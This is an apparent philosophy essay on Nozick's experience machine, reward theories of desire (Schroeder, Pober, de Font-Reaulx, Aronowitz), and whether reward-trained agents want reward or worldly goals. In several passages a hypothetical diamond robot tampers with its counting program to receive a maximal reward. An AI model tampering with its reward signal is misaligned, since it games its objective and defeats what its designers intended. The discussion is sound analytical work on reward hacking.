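The philosopher Robert Nozick devised a test of whether people care about anything beyond their own experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would enter it for life and forget having done so. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so you don't need to stay outside to help other people. Nozick asked whether you would enter.

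Philosophers have mostly used the example to argue against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Everitt and Hutter use the machine, which is in effect a delusion box for people, to illustrate the difference between two kinds of agent. They say that an agent that maximises reward would enter it, while an agent with a utility function over states of the environment would not.

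Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked students a version of the question, and 66 of 79 chose reality. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020 give similar figures for philosophers. But the answers change a good deal depending on which version of the question people are asked.

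| Choice | Share who chose the machine or the pill |
|---|---|
| Enter the machine (students) | 16% |
| Enter the machine (philosophers) | 13% |
| Stay in a machine that you are already in | 87% |
| Machine or reality for a stranger who has spent half her life in a machine | 55% for the machine |
| Take a pill that gives pleasure but doesn't change what you perceive | 53% |

An agent that cared only about pleasant experiences would enter the machine and stay there, while one that cared more about reality would refuse to enter, and would leave if it found itself inside. The answers suggest that many people would instead keep whichever life they had, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk.

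The 87% is weak evidence, though. It comes from only 24 people, whom De Brigard asked about a scenario in which life outside the machine was bad, and none of them answered Nozick's original question. In the pill study, which made a more direct comparison, 29% chose the machine and 53% chose the pill. Pills are more familiar than machines that replace your life, which may explain part of the difference. But the result also fits the idea that some people don't mind artificial pleasure as long as they stay in touch with the world.

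Some of Weijers's students refused to enter Nozick's experience machine because they had responsibilities to others. Nozick had told readers to set such concerns aside, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these answers as a distortion. That is reasonable when asking what makes a life good for the person living it. But the answers are useful evidence about what people want, since somebody who stays out of the machine to look after a child appears to have a goal about the child.

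A hedonist can reply, as Matthew Silverstein did in 2000, that pleasure also explains why people refuse to enter the experience machine. People learn to want things that have pleased them, and perhaps they refuse because the thought of entering the machine is unpleasant. But even if someone learned through pleasure to want to look after a child, it doesn't follow that the desire is for pleasure.

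### A theory of desire based on reward

Timothy Schroeder built a theory of desire on this difference between what produces a desire and what the desire is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Desire* (2009), he holds that to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. "Reward" here is a technical term for whatever triggers this kind of learning. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes the version that Schroeder later developed with Nomy Arpaly. It covers intrinsic desires, which are much the same as final goals.

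In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, an inexperienced dancer called Juan steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal because the smile signifies approval, then Juan has an intrinsic desire for her approval. The signal makes his attitude a desire, but he desires her approval rather than the signal. He has the desire even while asleep, because it consists in his reward system being organised so that representing her approval would help to produce a learning signal.

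In Nozick's machine, Juan would see a partner smile and his brain would produce the signal, but nobody would approve of him. On the reward theory, it would seem to him that his desire had come true when it hadn't. So he has a reason to refuse the machine, even though he learned from reward to want approval.

Carolyn Morillo drew a different conclusion from the same dopamine-releasing brain system. She took its activity to be pleasure, and identified desires with episodes of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some evidence against equating the activity with pleasure. Rats that have lost their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting on that system. This also complicates Everitt and Hutter's comparison, because their agent maximises a reward signal while Nozick's machine offers pleasant experiences, and in people the two may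 differ.

Critics doubt that a theory of learning can explain what desire is. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire*, moves between two senses of "reward". In the ordinary sense, a reward is something a person deserves or knowingly works for. In the technical sense, it is whatever drives a certain kind of learning, and a discovery about that need not apply to rewards in the ordinary sense. Schroeder's theory also implies that a creature could have desires even if it was by nature unable to move or feel, which many people will find hard to accept.

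### Does the diamond robot want diamonds?

If we treat the diamond robot's counting program as part of the robot, and the number it sends as the robot's representation of how many diamonds are in the room, the reward theory implies that the robot desires diamonds. A photograph in front of the lens would then give the robot a false belief without changing what it desires.

But the number might instead represent diamond-shaped patches in the image. Schroeder's theory develops the work of Fred Dretske, who thought that a creature's history determines what its internal states represent. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) explains Dretske's view with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system represents red pellets if the bird learned to peck when in that state partly because the state occurs when red pellets are there. In the robot's training,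 however, high counts occurred with both diamonds and diamond-shaped patches, so its history is consistent with the number representing either.

The reward theory also doesn't predict what the robot will do. If the robot happens to find a way to make the program always send 10, training will strengthen that behaviour, even if the robot wanted diamonds until then.

On a more widely held theory, to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring p about. If the robot understands that tampering will leave the room empty, and tampers anyway to get the 10, then on this theory it wants the 10 more than the diamonds. Dewey, and Ring and Orseau, were concerned with what agents choose, so this is the sense of wanting that matters for their arguments. Someone could accept that the robot desires diamonds in Schroeder's sense and still expect it to use the delusion box.

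### Where does an animal's reward come from?

Nobody writes a reward function for an animal, as engineers do for a robot. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but in the natural world an animal gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out their value for itself.

The simplest answer is that evolution fixed which sensations are rewarding, and that these rewards are all an animal values for their own sake. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) calls this view nativism and raises two objections. First, it implies that people value science and love only as means to the rewards that come from things like food and sex. Second, it implies that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces those rewards, yet people see similar behaviour, such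 as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem and can sometimes resist it.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest instead that animals have setpoints, which are desired levels of things like food and water, and that reward is the amount by which an action brings the animal closer to them. If θ is its present state, θ′ its state after the action and θ* the setpoint, then

reward = distance(θ, θ*) − distance(θ′, θ*)

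Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its distance from the setpoint is √(3² + 4²) = 5. One unit of water reduces the distance to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to √(2² + 4²), or about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. The animal therefore drinks first. Once it has had enough water, more water brings no reward.

They propose that people also form setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth, which would help explain why someone works for months to climb a mountain. On this account, reward measures progress towards a goal and isn't itself the goal. But an animal can measure its distance from a setpoint only through its own nerves. A drug that made the brain register plenty of water would produce the same reward as drinking, so the account doesn't settle whether the animal's goal is to have enough water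 or to register that it has.

### Reward as evidence of what is valuable

De Font-Reaulx thinks such accounts run into trouble because people expect reward to be both simple enough for an innate signal to carry, so that it can drive learning, and the thing the agent is ultimately trying to get. Innate signals can drive learning but are poor candidates for an ultimate goal, while sophisticated goals, such as proving a famous conjecture, are good candidates but too complex for an innate signal to carry. Also, if people learn their final goals, the learning process seems to need some earlier goal to guide it, which starts a regress.

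His solution is to treat the brain's reward signals as evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, which is what the mind tries to increase. He compares this with sight, where we use light on the retina to judge how far away a tree is, but our belief is about the tree and not the retina. A person who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, even though no new reward signal has arrived. Someone who knows that a reward signal is artificial can disregard it, as we disregard an optical illusion once we know how it works.

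This is close to Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, and it has a similar weakness. De Font-Reaulx notes that the learner arrives at the right values only if its signals don't systematically mislead it. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the learner will keep overvaluing sugar. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument also applies here, since no series of rewards can prove that reward is only evidence of value. If people treat reward as only evidence, something other than the rewards must have disposed them to do so.

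De Font-Reaulx also doesn't claim that basic value is anything in the world. He imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. In that case, Kurt still wants something other than a reward signal, but nothing in the world could give it to him.

### The distinctions a mind draws

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that we can look for a person's values in how they divide up their options, as well as in reward. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha sincerely rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks, "Meat or dairy?" If she asked instead whether she wanted something spicy, she might eat a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her old way of life, because its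 categories shape what she considers and therefore what she does.

An engineer can choose these divisions to suit a machine's reward. A robot that trims hedges needs to represent their height, while one that navigates a hedge maze needs only a floor plan. Aronowitz accepts that in such cases the divisions merely reflect the robot's values. People's divisions have other sources, including language and their own past. In one study, French speakers watching a video tended to mark a new event when somebody changed direction, but German speakers didn't. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) reverses the usual order by suggesting that a creature's goal may give rise to both its divisions and its rewards.

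So rewards alone don't determine which goals the diamond robot can have. If it plans with a single category for everything that glitters, it can't prefer diamonds to glass, even if every reward it received was for a diamond.

### Which systems have goals at all?

So far we have assumed that a reinforcement learner can have goals of some kind. Butlin defends that assumption. He thinks having a goal requires a history of learning or selection, but not every such history is enough. For example, a heart has a function because of natural selection, but it has no goals.

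Butlin contrasts two neural networks. AlexNet learned to label photographs from a training program that supplied the correct label after each attempt. AlexNet's answers had no effect on which photograph came next. DQN learned to play Atari games from changes in the score, and its moves affected what it saw next. It could therefore learn to make a move that earned nothing immediately but led to points later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and for this reason he counts DQN, but not AlexNet, as an agent.

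Butlin (2023) adds in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung prefers to rate systems on several scales, such as autonomy and long-term planning, instead of dividing them into agents and non-agents.

The diamond robot passes Butlin's test because it crosses the room now in order to pick up a diamond later. But it would also pass if it crossed the room for the sake of the count, so passing the test can show that a system has goals, but not whether those goals are about the world.

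### What the human case can prove

If even one person would refuse the machine because of what would happen to a child, then a creature can learn from reward and still have a goal about the world. That would refute the view that a creature trained by reward must want reward. It wouldn't refute Dewey, because people may not be reward-signal maximisers.

The example is much weaker evidence about how often reward produces goals of this kind. All people have similar brains, with innate needs and aversions, and they grow up among other people who teach them what to notice. An engineer who sends rewards to a neural network doesn't automatically supply any of this. The human case also doesn't show that whoever controls the rewards can choose the goal. Natural selection favoured animals that reproduced, but some of their descendants care more about proving theorems than about having children.

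Addiction shows how learning from reward can go wrong in people. As Pober describes it, the reward system compares the reward it predicted with the reward it received, and learns from the difference. An addict's system keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Suppose it predicts 10 from the drug and 6 from dinner with friends, but the drug delivers only 4. A healthy system would soon lower its prediction for the drug below 6, and the person would go to dinner. The addict's prediction stays high, so the addict takes the drug again.

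An addict of this kind isn't maximising the reward signal, because dinner would have brought more reward. The addict may not be pursuing a signal at all, since a drug is a thing in the world. The drug interferes with the process that should teach the person what is worth pursuing. Pober acknowledges that the neuroscientists whose data he uses interpret the data differently.

Philosophers disagree about whether the addict desires the drug. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with what the system treats as a reward when the person receives it. They conclude that addictive behaviour comes from a faulty prediction and not from the person's intrinsic desires, and that the addict is therefore less responsible for it. Pober identifies desires with what the system expects to be rewarding, so on his view the addict does desire the drug. He argues that a desire has to move us before we get the thing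 we want, and only the expectation comes early enough. He cites an experiment in which monkeys learned to press a lever for juice when a light came on. Their dopamine cells responded at first to the juice and later to the light.

It makes little difference to someone who relies on an addict which theory is correct. An addicted parent may sincerely want their child to flourish and still leave the child without dinner. Similarly, it would make little difference to the designers of a diamond robot whether it desired diamonds in Schroeder's sense if it had learned to spend its days rewriting the counting program.
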